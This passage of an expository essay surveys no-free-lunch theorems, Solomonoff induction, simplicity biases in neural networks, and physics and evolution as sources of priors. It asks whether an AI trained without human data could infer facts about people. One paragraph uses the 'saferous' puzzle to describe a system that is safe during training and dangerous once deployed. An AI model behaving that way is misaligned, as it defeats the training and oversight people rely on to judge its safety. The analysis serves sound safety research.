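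Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and it is certainly no help with sparse data, since the learner has seen nearly everything. They then prove something more useful about an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. When the examples are a small random part of a large and easily described set of inputs, its error rate on the remaining inputs is at most roughly

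2 × (complexity of the true function in bits) / (number of examples).

With a 500-bit function and 100,000 examples, the formula limits the error rate to 1 percent. The exact bound also contains constants of a few hundred bits, which could double that figure. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the formula's limit exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing, though the algorithm might still do well.

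The guarantee also requires the examples to be a fair sample. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its own first digit. A learner shown only the first eight strings sees only the label 0, so the simplest rule that fits is that the label is always 0. That rule is wrong for all eight remaining strings. With a random half of the strings, the learner would probably have found the real rule. Training an AI on technical data while withholding everything about people is much like showing it only the first eight strings, so the guarantee doesn't cover inferences from the technical data to the withheld facts.

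In practice, no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior or run this algorithm exactly. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing which shorter programs run forever without producing it, and no general procedure can determine this. Lattimore and Hutter suggest ordinary compression software as an approximation, but their theorem doesn't establish how well it would work.

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* mentions that some sequences defeat even Solomonoff's method. Putnam's trick produces one by always adding the bit that the predictor did not expect. Unlike Putnam's original sequence, this one can't be generated by any program, because Solomonoff's method eventually learns to predict every sequence that a program can generate. A world that produced such a sequence would have to be more complicated than anything a computer could simulate.

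### Which sets of problems keep search algorithms tied

A non-uniform prior does not always make some search algorithms perform better than others. *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, 2001) worked out exactly when all search algorithms perform equally well on a set of problems. This happens if and only if the set is closed under permutation, as McDermott explains in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019). A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the inputs always gives a function in the set.

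The 19 possible arrangements of one coin in 19 boxes form a closed set, because shuffling the boxes always gives another of the 19 arrangements. Now suppose the coin is never in boxes 11 to 19. The set is no longer closed, because some shuffles would put the coin in one of those boxes. Someone who starts at box 1 and works up now finds the coin after 5.5 openings on average, while someone who starts at box 19 and works down needs 14.5.

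Closed sets are extremely rare. The eight yes-or-no functions on three inputs fall into four groups, according to how many times they output yes. A closed set has to contain all or none of each group, so only 16 of the 256 possible sets are closed. With ten inputs, there are 1,024 functions in 11 groups, and only about one set in 10^305 is closed. Igel and Toussaint conclude in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the number of closed sets is negligible compared with the number of all sets.

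This rarity is weaker evidence than it looks. McDermott cites a reply by Whitley and Watson, who point out that any set of problems is just as improbable, including the set people want to solve. Nobody chooses problems by drawing a set at random from all possible sets. Assuming that they do is the same kind of mistake as treating all functions as equally likely.

A more convincing argument is that some common types of problem do not form a closed set. One example is finding the shortest route through a number of cities. Two routes that share most of their roads have similar lengths, and if you shuffled the lengths among the routes at random, the result would usually fit no possible map. McDermott reports proofs that this and other common types of problem are not closed. He also cites Wegener's more general point that people only try to optimise functions that have a short description, some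 structure and a reasonably fast way of calculating their values. Most shuffled versions of these functions have none of those properties.

McDermott divides functions into those whose structure helps a search algorithm, those whose structure misleads it, and those with no structure. The last group is by far the largest, and no algorithm beats random search on it. Later theorems show that two particular algorithms can also tie on sets much smaller than the closed sets, sometimes on just two functions. But as far as McDermott knows, nobody has shown that a good algorithm loses to random search on any problem people care about.

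Igel and Toussaint also extended the theorem to problems that aren't equally likely. Search algorithms still perform equally well on average if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. Functions with different collections of values can have very different probabilities.

Laplace's rule satisfies this condition because the order of heads and tails doesn't affect the probability it gives a sequence. It still predicts a strongly biased coin well, so, as with the coin in the boxes, a tie between search algorithms doesn't prevent good prediction.

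An Occam prior also breaks the tie in search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves this for sufficiently large search spaces by comparing functions that have a single 1 and are 0 everywhere else. A function whose 1 is in an easily described place, such as the first box, has a short program, so it has a much higher prior probability than a function whose 1 is at a long, patternless address, even though one is a shuffled version of the other. An algorithm that tries the easily described places first therefore has an advantage, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a large one.

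Wolpert thinks critics often claim too much when they show that real problems are unevenly distributed. This doesn't tell them which algorithm suits those problems, and an algorithm that does better on some distributions does worse on others. Critics therefore need evidence that real problems have a particular kind of order, and if that evidence is the past success of their methods, they can be accused of circular reasoning.

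### The worst case with uneven inputs

None of these replies refutes the textbook theorem about worst cases, whose conclusion doesn't involve an average. Critics have objected instead that its hard case spreads the inputs evenly over a large set, while real inputs are very unevenly distributed. Most possible arrangements of pixels, for instance, never appear in a photograph.

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, adapted the theorem to meet this objection. They measure how spread out the inputs are by Rényi entropy. For a distribution Q and a number α between 0 and 1, it is

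H_α(Q) = ln(Σ Q(x)^α) / (1 − α),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. At α = 1, the formula gives way to the usual Shannon entropy. The exponential of the entropy, exp(H_α), works as an effective number of inputs. If N inputs are equally likely, it is N for every α. If one input turns up half of the time and 1,000 others share the remaining half equally, it is 1,001 at α = 0, 532 at α = 1/2 and only 63 at α = 1. Higher values of α give less weight to rare inputs.

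The original theorem's threshold for the number of examples was half the number of possible inputs. The new version takes a number of examples, n₀, and considers only distributions whose effective number of inputs is at most 2n₀, however many inputs are possible. For any learner with n₀ examples or fewer, there is such a distribution and a true function for which the learner's expected error is at least 25 percent on yes-or-no questions, or 47 percent on questions with 19 possible answers.

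There are about 10^30 possible inputs with 100 yes-or-no features, so the original theorem would put the threshold at half of 10^30 examples. If the effective number of inputs can be as high as a million, the new theorem puts it at 500,000. Unevenness therefore makes worst-case learning much easier, but it does not remove the limit.

Suzuki and Wang relax the assumption about how widely the inputs may be spread, but they still allow the true function to be any function at all, including one with no pattern. Their proof selects 2n₀ of the possible inputs, makes them equally likely and applies the original theorem to them. Because the resulting hard distribution is even, the proof doesn't show that every uneven distribution has a hard case of this size.

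They also prove that with enough data relative to the effective number of inputs, a learner's error on new cases will be close to its error on the examples, however large or complicated its model is. This holds for any deterministic learner that ignores the order of its examples. Their bound is very cautious, though. With a million equally likely inputs, it takes about 235 billion examples to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the two error rates differ by less than ten percentage points. With that much data, the learner has already seen nearly every new case, so the guarantee does not help a learner that has never seen the makers' hands.

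You also can't easily check whether the limit applies to a given problem. Suzuki and Wang note that estimating the entropy of a real distribution would take at least as much data as learning from it. They also accept that nobody can explain the success of machine learning without assuming something about the true function or the distribution of the data. Critics who say that the true functions in our world tend to be simple are making such an assumption, and the new theorem gives no reason to think they are wrong.

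## Where could a well-matched prior come from?

Critics of the no-free-lunch objection say that a learner only has to do well in our world, and that our world is orderly. The best answer is that nobody could know this without induction. People have found order almost everywhere they have looked, but a learner has to make predictions about places where nobody has looked yet. Concluding that those places are orderly too assumes what the critics wanted to show. Hume made this argument against the principle that nature is uniform, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the debate about the theorems has reached the same difficulty.

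The critics' claim also leaves open which kind of order to expect. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented word, "saferous", adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A response is saferous if it is safe while a certain condition holds and dangerous afterwards. The condition can be anything that holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once the system is in use. Engineers who reward only safe responses during training therefore also reward only saferous ones, and they can't tell from the training data which of the two the system has learned. An AI that studies technical data faces a similar ambiguity. Machine parts made from one drawing are nearly identical, but the drawing doesn't show whether their makers are too.

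### Averaging over priors instead of functions

Wolpert (2021) argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that an uneven distribution of problems doesn't by itself favour any method. If you average over all possible priors instead of all possible functions, any two methods still tie. Loosely speaking, method A beats method B under as many priors as B beats A.

In the 19-value example, a prior is a list of 19^19 probabilities, one for each function, that add up to one. Averaged over all such lists, every function has the same probability, because nothing distinguishes one place in the list from another. A method's expected accuracy under a prior is its average accuracy across the functions, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging that accuracy over all priors therefore gives the same result as a uniform prior, under which all methods tie.

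Suppose a learner knows that the number of keys on a panel is related to the number of fingers its makers have. That rules out the uniform prior, under which the two are unrelated. But some makers might give every finger a key, and others might keep the thumb free to hold the panel. Five keys would mean five fingers in the first case and six in the second, and the learner doesn't know which kind of makers built the panel.

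Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert faces the same problem again with priors, since he has to explain why they should all count equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning problems. If they are right, the tie between methods is not evidence that an AI's prior will fit our world badly, but they still have to explain why it would fit well.

### Learning from past problems

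People usually trust a method because it worked on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to learning from earlier problems. Suppose a learner faces a series of N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k outputs. We can generously assume that it sees the whole function after each problem. If we number the k^n possible functions, the series becomes a larger table, with one row for each problem and one of those numbers in each row. By the earlier proof, after the learner has seen m rows, each possible function comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of the tables that are still possible.

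Suppose the learner has solved ten 19-value problems, and the function was a straight line every time. Under a uniform prior over series of problems, the chance that the eleventh function is a line is 361 in 19^19, or about 1 in 5.5 sextillion, the same as before the first problem. Under the same prior, a learner that had studied the hands and control panels of a thousand other species would have no reason to expect the next species to resemble them.

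Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to examine whether billions of years of evolution could have produced a good bias. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Every day, the creatures all face the same input, and only those whose output equals it survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. Because the population is infinite, it starts with enough variety that the model needs no mutations.

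If all functions are equally common at first, 1 creature in 6,859 survives the three days. The survivors all give the right outputs for 4, 8 and 11, but only 1 in 19 of them survives a new input on day four, the same proportion as on day one. Natural selection here removes creatures exactly as Bayes's rule eliminates hypotheses, and it has not made the population any better at responding to inputs it has not yet met.

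An uneven starting population changes the result. Suppose 1 percent of the creatures compute f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. By the same arithmetic as for the Bayesian learner, that 1 percent grows to almost 99 percent of the survivors after three days, and nearly all of those survivors get through day four. If the 1 percent instead compute the rival formula, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), they also dominate after three days. But their formula is wrong for every input except the first three, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the survivors get through day four. This badly matched bias leaves the population much worse off than no bias would.

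Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution started from an uneven population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even in the chemical soup where life began. Functions that simple circuits can compute, such as f(x) = x, would then have been more common than patternless ones. On this account, the first bias came from physics rather than learning.

This doesn't refute Hume, because what we know about early chemistry also comes from induction. But a prior can be well matched without anyone being able to prove that it is. To predict what an AI could infer about people, we need to know what prior it will have and how well that prior fits the world, not whether the AI could defend it against a sceptic.

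### Assumptions that the user supplies

Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that learning depends on a single assumption about the world. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing two claims. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A doctor reading a scan and an engineer testing a bridge rely on different assumptions, and each can defend their own.

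Their defence of cross-validation, which is relative to the user's list of candidates, extends to many other standard methods. Each needs a *model* from the user, meaning a set of candidate functions or a prior over them, and has guarantees relative to that model. One such guarantee is for the method of picking whichever candidate makes the fewest mistakes on the data. With M candidates and n randomly drawn examples of a yes-or-no question, its expected error rate is higher than the best candidate's by at most

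√(ln M / 2n).

With a million candidates and 1,000 examples, this is about 8 percentage points. With ten examples it is 83 points, so the guarantee is useless for very sparse data. The guarantee also compares the method only with the best available candidate, so if every candidate is wrong half the time, the method will be too.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that someone still has to justify the model. That justification will rest on earlier inferences, which had assumptions of their own, and tracing those assumptions back soon leads to Hume's original problem.

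If an AI has no human data, it matters who supplies its model, because human engineers' assumptions about what is worth considering may reflect what they know about people. The engineers may not know what they have assumed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it is debatable whether deep learning can be cleanly separated into a method and a model, so there may be no list of candidate hypotheses to check.

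### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues ask how a learner could do nearly as well as any other method it could realistically have used, again without trying to prove that the world is orderly. Their answer builds on a property of log loss. Suppose you combine two predictors by averaging the probabilities they give to each whole sequence. The mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that either predictor gave it, so its loss is at most 1 bit more than the better predictor's, however long the sequence is. If you mix 1,000 predictors equally, the loss is at most 10 bits more than the best predictor's.

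This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, because all the predictors in the mixture may be bad. Wolpert himself counts guarantees of this general kind as free lunches. He considers them weak when applied to real science, where people compare only a few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation.

Solomonoff's universal prior is also a mixture, and it favours short programs. But how long a program has to be depends on what is already available to it. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, you could send someone *Hamlet* as the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads the play or just its title. Each message is shorter than the one before, but the compressed file only works if the recipient can unpack it, and the title only works if they already have a copy of the play. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner has access to its *information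 vantage point*. For an AI program, this includes its own code, the software and files on its computer, and whatever it can reach over a network. Their version of Solomonoff's method favours programs that are short when they can draw on all of this.

They use this idea to explain what is wrong with the rival formula in the 19-value example. It is easy to write a program that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4, but a program that settled on the rival formula before seeing all three examples would need the equivalent of those examples written into it.

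Their Theorem 3 generalises this. Write q for the vantage point, p for the rival's code and x for the sequence to be predicted. Then, for every x,

(loss of the universal learner with q) − (loss of the rival) ≤ I + a constant,

where I is how many bits lower the universal learner's loss on x would be if it could read p as well as q. This is a version of mutual information for individual strings. The proof is short. A universal learner that could read p could run the rival, so it would do at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. The rival's advantage over the learner with only q therefore can't be much larger than the advantage of a learner with both p and q, which is I.

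Suppose x records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A rival with the results written into its code has no loss, while the universal learner loses about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because the rival's code contains about 1,000 bits of information about the tosses. A rival that always gives heads a 90 percent chance contains almost no information about any particular sequence, so it can never beat the learner by much. In general, a rival beats the learner by a large margin only if it starts with information about the data that the learner lacks.

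Theorem 5 shows that a small program can't reliably invent a well-informed rival. If a program of r bits uses the vantage point and random choices to write the rival's code, that code will on average contain at most about r bits of extra information about x. The chance of exceeding that limit by k bits is at most 1 in 2^k. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. A short program could print the whole library, including a book that holds the answers you want, but the directions to that book would be as long as the book.

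Both theorems show only that no realistic rival would do much better than the learner, which may still predict badly. The constant in Theorem 3 is also a problem when data are sparse. Singling out the makers' number of fingers from six possibilities takes only 2.6 bits, so if the constant were 3 bits, the learner could miss that fact entirely without violating the bound. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a suitable choice of reference computer keeps the constants small, but a constant small enough to ignore over a long sequence may still matter for a single fact.

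Theorem 3 also applies only to log loss. If the learner has to predict the next bit instead of giving it a probability, Putnam's trick produces a sequence on which the learner is wrong every time. One of two fixed strategies, always answering 0 or always answering 1, is right at least half the time on the same sequence.

### Sterkenburg's objections

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that no universal predictor exists. Such a predictor would have to learn every pattern that a computer program can generate, and also be something a computer can run. Putnam's trick shows that no predictor can meet both conditions.

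Solomonoff's method meets the first condition and comes close to the second. A computer can approximate the probability of any whole sequence with estimates that only rise toward the true value. But to predict the next bit, it has to divide one such estimate by another, and the ratio can go up or down. The predictions eventually settle, but there is no general way to tell how close they are to their final values. To make a prediction, you have to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the method becomes an ordinary program and is no longer universal.

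Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and treat the universal learner as an ideal that shows what would be possible with unlimited computing power. Approximating it directly takes an enormous amount of computation. One approach runs all programs side by side and gives each n-bit program 1/2^n of the computing time, so a 100-bit program would run about 10^30 times more slowly than it would on its own.

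Sterkenburg's other main objection is that simplicity depends on the description language. Defenders of Solomonoff's method point out that a string's Kolmogorov complexities in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to encode a translator between the languages. That difference matters little for very long strings. But for any particular string, you can design a language in which it is simple. For example, a language with a one-symbol command for the rival formula makes that formula simpler than f(x) = x.

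Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Sterkenburg that absolute simplicity is too vague, because any prior can be described as a preference for short descriptions in some language. But they argue that a learner can't adopt just any language, because it has to start with those its vantage point provides. A learner with ordinary software would have to spend extra bits describing the one-symbol language before using it. So learners in different circumstances can have different priors. That may disappoint a philosopher who wants a universal answer to Hume, but it matters less for understanding a particular AI, because its developers can inspect much of what they gave it.

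Sterkenburg also thinks it is unhelpful to describe real AI systems as approximations of Solomonoff's method, because every method a computer can run is such an approximation for some choice of language and computing limits. He would rather ask what inductive bias a particular system has and what kind of data that bias suits. This applies even to the preference for simple functions that researchers have measured in some neural networks.

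### Bias as stored knowledge

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* describes a hypothetical large neural network whose random initial settings happen to be exactly those of a fully trained network. It has learned nothing, so all of its abilities count as inductive bias, yet it has the same knowledge as the trained network. The paper concludes that built-in knowledge differs from learned knowledge only in where it came from.

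According to the essay, a useful bias has to come from design or learning, because there are far too many possible settings for anyone to find good ones by luck. Before the deep learning era, researchers put some of their own knowledge into image-recognition software by designing it around patterns they thought were important. For example, some programs found the edges in a picture and counted how many faced each direction. People are also born with a lot of knowledge, such as a talent for recognising faces, because natural selection adjusted the starting point over many generations. The author thinks that if a superintelligence began with exactly the right bias for discovering gravity, another superintelligence would have had to design it.

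In the 19-value example, a bias toward f(x) = x replaces about 68 bits of data. With a uniform prior, a learner has to see all 19 values to identify the function, which is about 81 bits. A learner that gives f(x) = x a prior probability of 1 percent is almost certain of it after three values, or about 13 bits.

This bias didn't take much knowledge to build, though. A learner could give 1 percent probability to each of 100 short rules without any idea which of them is true. It doesn't need much luck either, because a short program can favour all short rules at once. The essay's argument is therefore weaker against general biases, such as a preference for simplicity, than against detailed ones. If a new AI already favoured the truth about thousands of human customs, words and body parts, that information must have come from somewhere, and by Theorem 5 a short program couldn't have produced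 it. But a learner could get a single small fact right by chance. If it guesses among six possible numbers of fingers, it will be right one time in six.

### What an AI without human data could start from

Ebtekar and colleagues' framework applies to AI systems that are denied human data, though they don't discuss such systems. In their account, an engineer determines an AI's vantage point when she builds it. She can pass on any information she has, but she can't create more. To keep the AI ignorant of people, she therefore has to check everything she gives it, including its code, initial settings and training data.

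They also suggest a way to tell whether a learner fails because of its algorithm or its data. Image classifiers often distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If the universal learner would make the same mistake from the same pictures, no better algorithm will fix it, and the engineers have to supply more information. Otherwise, a better algorithm might help. Likewise, an AI's failure to infer withheld facts about people is reassuring only if a much better learner with the same information would also fail. Nobody can run the universal learner, so engineers have to look at what could supply a well-matched prior.

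A preference for simplicity is the easiest thing to supply, but it contains almost no information about people. Ebtekar and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's method on sequences from random programs, without any real-world data. They add that this training alone can't explain the networks' good performance on new inputs, so the networks' design must have helped. A preference for simplicity would lead a learner to favour a plain rule, such as one key per finger, over a complicated one. But it wouldn't favour five fingers over four, because both are equally easy to describe.

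Physics can also contribute to the prior without any information about people, because its laws would be the same whatever kind of creature built the AI. Those laws can still help narrow down what the makers are like. For instance, the stiffness of the springs under a keyboard's keys limits how weak the makers' fingers could be. Scientific records are less neutral than the laws, because people chose what to measure and which units to use.

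Biology contains more information about people. Some of its principles, such as natural selection, would apply to any makers that evolved. But records of actual organisms are often evidence about people, because we are related to them. Most lizards have five toes on each foot, a pattern that they and we inherited from a common ancestor. A learner that knew lizard anatomy and suspected the makers were related to lizards could guess how many fingers the makers have without seeing a control panel. The training data for an AI that predicts how proteins fold would probably include human proteins as well.

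The design of the network is another possible source. The sliding window in older image networks reflects a fact about images in general, not about people. The transformer, today's dominant design, is harder to classify, because researchers first developed it to translate human languages. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. Either way, the number of options limits how much a design choice can reveal. Choosing one of eight designs conveys at most 3 bits about anything, so a hundred such choices convey at most 300. That would be enough to specify how many fingers people have, but there is no obvious reason why choices that improve language prediction would depend on that number.

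Training can introduce far more human information than the design does. If developers start with a model trained on human text, the new AI starts with everything that model has stored about people, even if they then train it only on technical problems. The problems themselves reflect what people find useful or interesting. If people also grade the answers, the grades contain information about their preferences.

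A cautious engineer could avoid most of this by starting with random settings and training the network first on sequences from random programs. She would still have to choose a programming language for those programs, and people designed the available languages.

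## What regularities do physics, evolution and human artifacts offer a learner?

A preference for simplicity would help an AI without human data only if the world mostly produces simple data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that it does in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Wolpert's theorem averages over data sets that are almost all patternless, but Goldblum and colleagues think that real data sets from very different fields share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to finding it.

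### How compressible real data are

Most files cannot be produced by a program much shorter than they are, because there are far fewer short programs than files. If you pick a file uniformly at random, the chance that some program at least k bits shorter produces it is at most 1 in 2^(k−1). For k = 100, that is less than 1 in 10^29.

Goldblum and colleagues ran an ordinary compression program on a large collection of Amazon reviews and on LibriSpeech, a set of recordings of people reading aloud. The reviews shrank to 393.2 megabytes and the recordings to 8.36 gigabytes, including the code needed to decompress them. A uniformly random file the same size as the original reviews would have less than a 1 in 10^1,292,913,987 chance of compressing that far.

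Some of the saving could have come from a wasteful file format. To check, the researchers shuffled the data, which keeps the contents but destroys their order. The shuffled reviews took 836.7 megabytes, more than twice as much as the originals, and the shuffled recordings took 9.69 gigabytes. So the order of the data contains a lot of structure, especially in the reviews. Both collections record people writing or speaking, though, so they don't show how compressible technical data are.

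A learner that predicts labels also needs the labels to follow from the inputs in some regular way. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained networks as compressors. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, storing that label takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the log loss. They added the size of the compressed network and about 2.5 kilobytes of code to the size of the stored labels. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the total was well below the size of a plain list of the labels. They also proved that if the labels are uniformly random and there are enough of them, no network of limited size can predict them appreciably better than chance.

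These results rule out the uniform distribution for those data sets. Goldblum and colleagues concede that nobody can prove mathematically what real data sets are like, and that their observations may not hold for all of them. Wolpert's reply to critics still applies, because showing that problems are unevenly distributed doesn't establish which learner suits them.

### Whether neural networks favour simple functions

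Goldblum and colleagues tested how general a network's bias is by giving image networks a task they were badly designed for. These networks use the small sliding window described earlier, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel for each column, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The networks still predicted new rows well. A mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of that success.

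They also measured the probabilities that GPT-3, an early large language model, gave to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence, as it does under Solomonoff's prior. But GPT-3 had trained on an enormous amount of human text, so we can infer little from this about an AI that has seen none.

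Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from versions of the language model GPT-2 whose parameters were still random. They scored each sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random sequences averaged 98.36, and those from the untrained models averaged about 98.00. The gap is tiny, but with so many samples, chance can't explain it. Sequences from models trained on text averaged between 46 and 61, so almost all of the preference for repetition in this test came from human data.

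In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger bias in which functions untrained networks compute. They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers gave small networks random settings 100 million times and recorded the function each one computed. They estimated each function's complexity, K, from how well the list of its 128 answers compressed. In networks with the usual kind of settings, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K).

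This rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so simple functions as a group get about as much probability as complex ones. If the preference for simplicity were slightly weaker, with probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at one level of complexity would have 1,024 times as much total probability as those at a level 100 bits lower.

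Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the random starting values. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 examples, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. Networks with the strong bias predicted simple functions well. Networks with a weaker bias did much worse, even though they still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. Both kinds did badly on very complex functions. With images, the advantage of the strong bias similarly shrank when the researchers made the labels more random.

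The bias seems to come largely from the networks' design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports a related bias in common designs even without gradient descent, the usual training method. An earlier paper from Mingard's group, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), found that training produces a given function about as often as random draws from the settings that fit the data. It also notes that a bias toward simplicity probably worsens predictions on data closer to random.

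A preference for simplicity can be wrong even for data with plenty of structure. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 20 data sets in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They changed neural networks' preference for simplicity by using a training procedure to redesign the activation function, the calculation that each artificial neuron applies to its input. For recognising images, the procedure found little improvement on the standard activation functions. For predicting numerical values, it found new ones that did better by making the networks' functions more complex. On 16 data sets in tables, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, but networks with redesigned activation functions caught up.

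Teney and colleagues suggest that tables are difficult because a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The image networks could still succeed on tables because a network can predict well without being the best available. But scientific measurements and engineering records often come as tables and numerical values, so an AI trained on technical data may need more information about its world than the fact that the world tends to be simple.

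### Physics

Physics provides some of that more specific order. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) ask how networks with a few million adjustable numbers can recognise cats. An arbitrary function could assign a different probability of showing a cat to each of the 256^1,000,000 possible images with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey. They argue that the laws of physics produce data with three helpful properties.

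The equations of physics tend to be of low order, meaning that they multiply only a few quantities together at a time, usually two to four. Physical laws are also local, meaning that things directly affect only what is next to them. Finally, the laws have symmetries, which means they stay the same after some change, such as moving the whole experiment or repeating it the next day.

Suppose a microphone takes 1,000 readings of air pressure and a learner wants to know how probable each possible recording is. Without restrictions, there is no limit to how many numbers the learner might need to describe the probabilities. Lin and colleagues show how the three properties reduce the count. If the logarithm of the probability involves products of at most two readings, the learner needs 501,501 numbers. If only neighbouring readings interact, it needs 2,000. If the same rule also applies at every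 moment, it needs three.

A similar restriction would settle the 19-value example. Suppose the learner knows that each step from one input to the next changes the output by the same amount. That leaves only the 361 straight lines out of 19^19 functions, and two observations are enough to pick one. The rival formula is ruled out because its steps vary in size. The three observations could not justify such a restriction, but physicists have a lot of evidence for the symmetries they use.

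This kind of order allows large inferences from the right data. Lin and colleagues describe how about ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistical pattern of the oldest light in the universe. The Planck satellite recorded that light, along with radio noise from our galaxy, as about 10^12 numbers. Scientists can work backwards through the stages that produced these data to estimate the original ten.

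But simple laws do not always produce data that look simple. Lin and colleagues point out that if you discard some of the variables from a very simple physical system's data, the remaining data will usually follow a complicated pattern. Removing everything about people from a data set also discards variables. If engineers spaced some keys to fit human fingers, a learner that has never encountered fingers may see only an unexplained preference for certain distances.

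*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that low-order equations don't explain how networks find the functions we care about, which connect pixels to things the size of dogs. The objection also matters for inferring facts about the makers of artifacts, because hands and control panels are much closer in scale to dogs than to particles.

Physics sets some limits on what makers could be like. If you double an animal's height and keep its proportions, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-section of its legs only fourfold. A learner that knew the strength of gravity and of living tissue could therefore rule out makers the size of mountains, but it could not use the same reasoning to determine whether makers had four fingers or five.

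### Evolution

If the makers evolved, a learner can also use regularities in living things. Common descent, the inheritance of features from shared ancestors, is the most informative about details, though it would not help with makers from another planet. Because of common descent, lizards' toes are a clue to human fingers, and a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper all have one bone nearest the body followed by two side by side.

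Common descent also preserves outcomes that could have been different. Some early four-limbed animals had eight digits on a limb, and the usual limit of five came later. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* calls evolution the outstanding example of a field governed by what biologists often call "frozen accidents". Descendants inherit these accidents, so you can learn them by studying a related species but not from the laws of nature.

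Convergent evolution is more useful to a learner that knows none of the makers' relatives. It occurs when separate lineages evolve similar solutions to the same problem. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because both have to move quickly through water, although the dolphin's ancestors lived on land. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes in which a lens focuses an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells. The wiring differs, however. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of that layer and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while in octopus eyes they run behind it.

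A learner might therefore expect makers of machines to have some way of sensing objects at a distance and some way of gripping them. That doesn't imply fingers, since elephants grip with trunks and octopuses with arms.

Genetic variation may also favour simple forms before natural selection has any effect. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument by comparing mutation to a monkey typing at random. The monkey is much more likely to type a 21-character program that prints 0101 and so on for a thousand digits than to type the digits themselves. Genes are like the program because they contain instructions that an organism follows as it develops. Random mutations should therefore produce forms with short instructions more often, and symmetrical forms have short instructions because the same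 parts repeat.

In one evolutionary simulation, square tiles stuck together according to rules in an artificial genome. Selection favored shapes made of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. Only 17 of them belong to the two most symmetrical classes, yet those 17 made up about 30 percent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations, about 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Since selection did not distinguish between these shapes, the preference for symmetry must have come from the mutations.

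Real molecules show a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues studied RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that folds up on itself. Molecules 30 units long have about three million possible folding patterns, but only 17,603 appeared in a database of natural RNA, and these tended to be simple. How often random RNA sequences folded into each natural pattern predicted fairly well how common that pattern was, with a correlation of 0.71. Ebtekar and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that evolution started with a bias toward simple functions.

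The evidence is much weaker for whole bodies. Johnston and colleagues mention studies of teeth and leaves in which mutations more often led to simpler forms, but they accept that their argument may not hold for traits that depend on many genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias toward simpler forms in biomorphs, branching computer-drawn creatures that the biologist Richard Dawkins designed as a simplified model of development, but says that clear evidence from real developing organisms will be harder to obtain.

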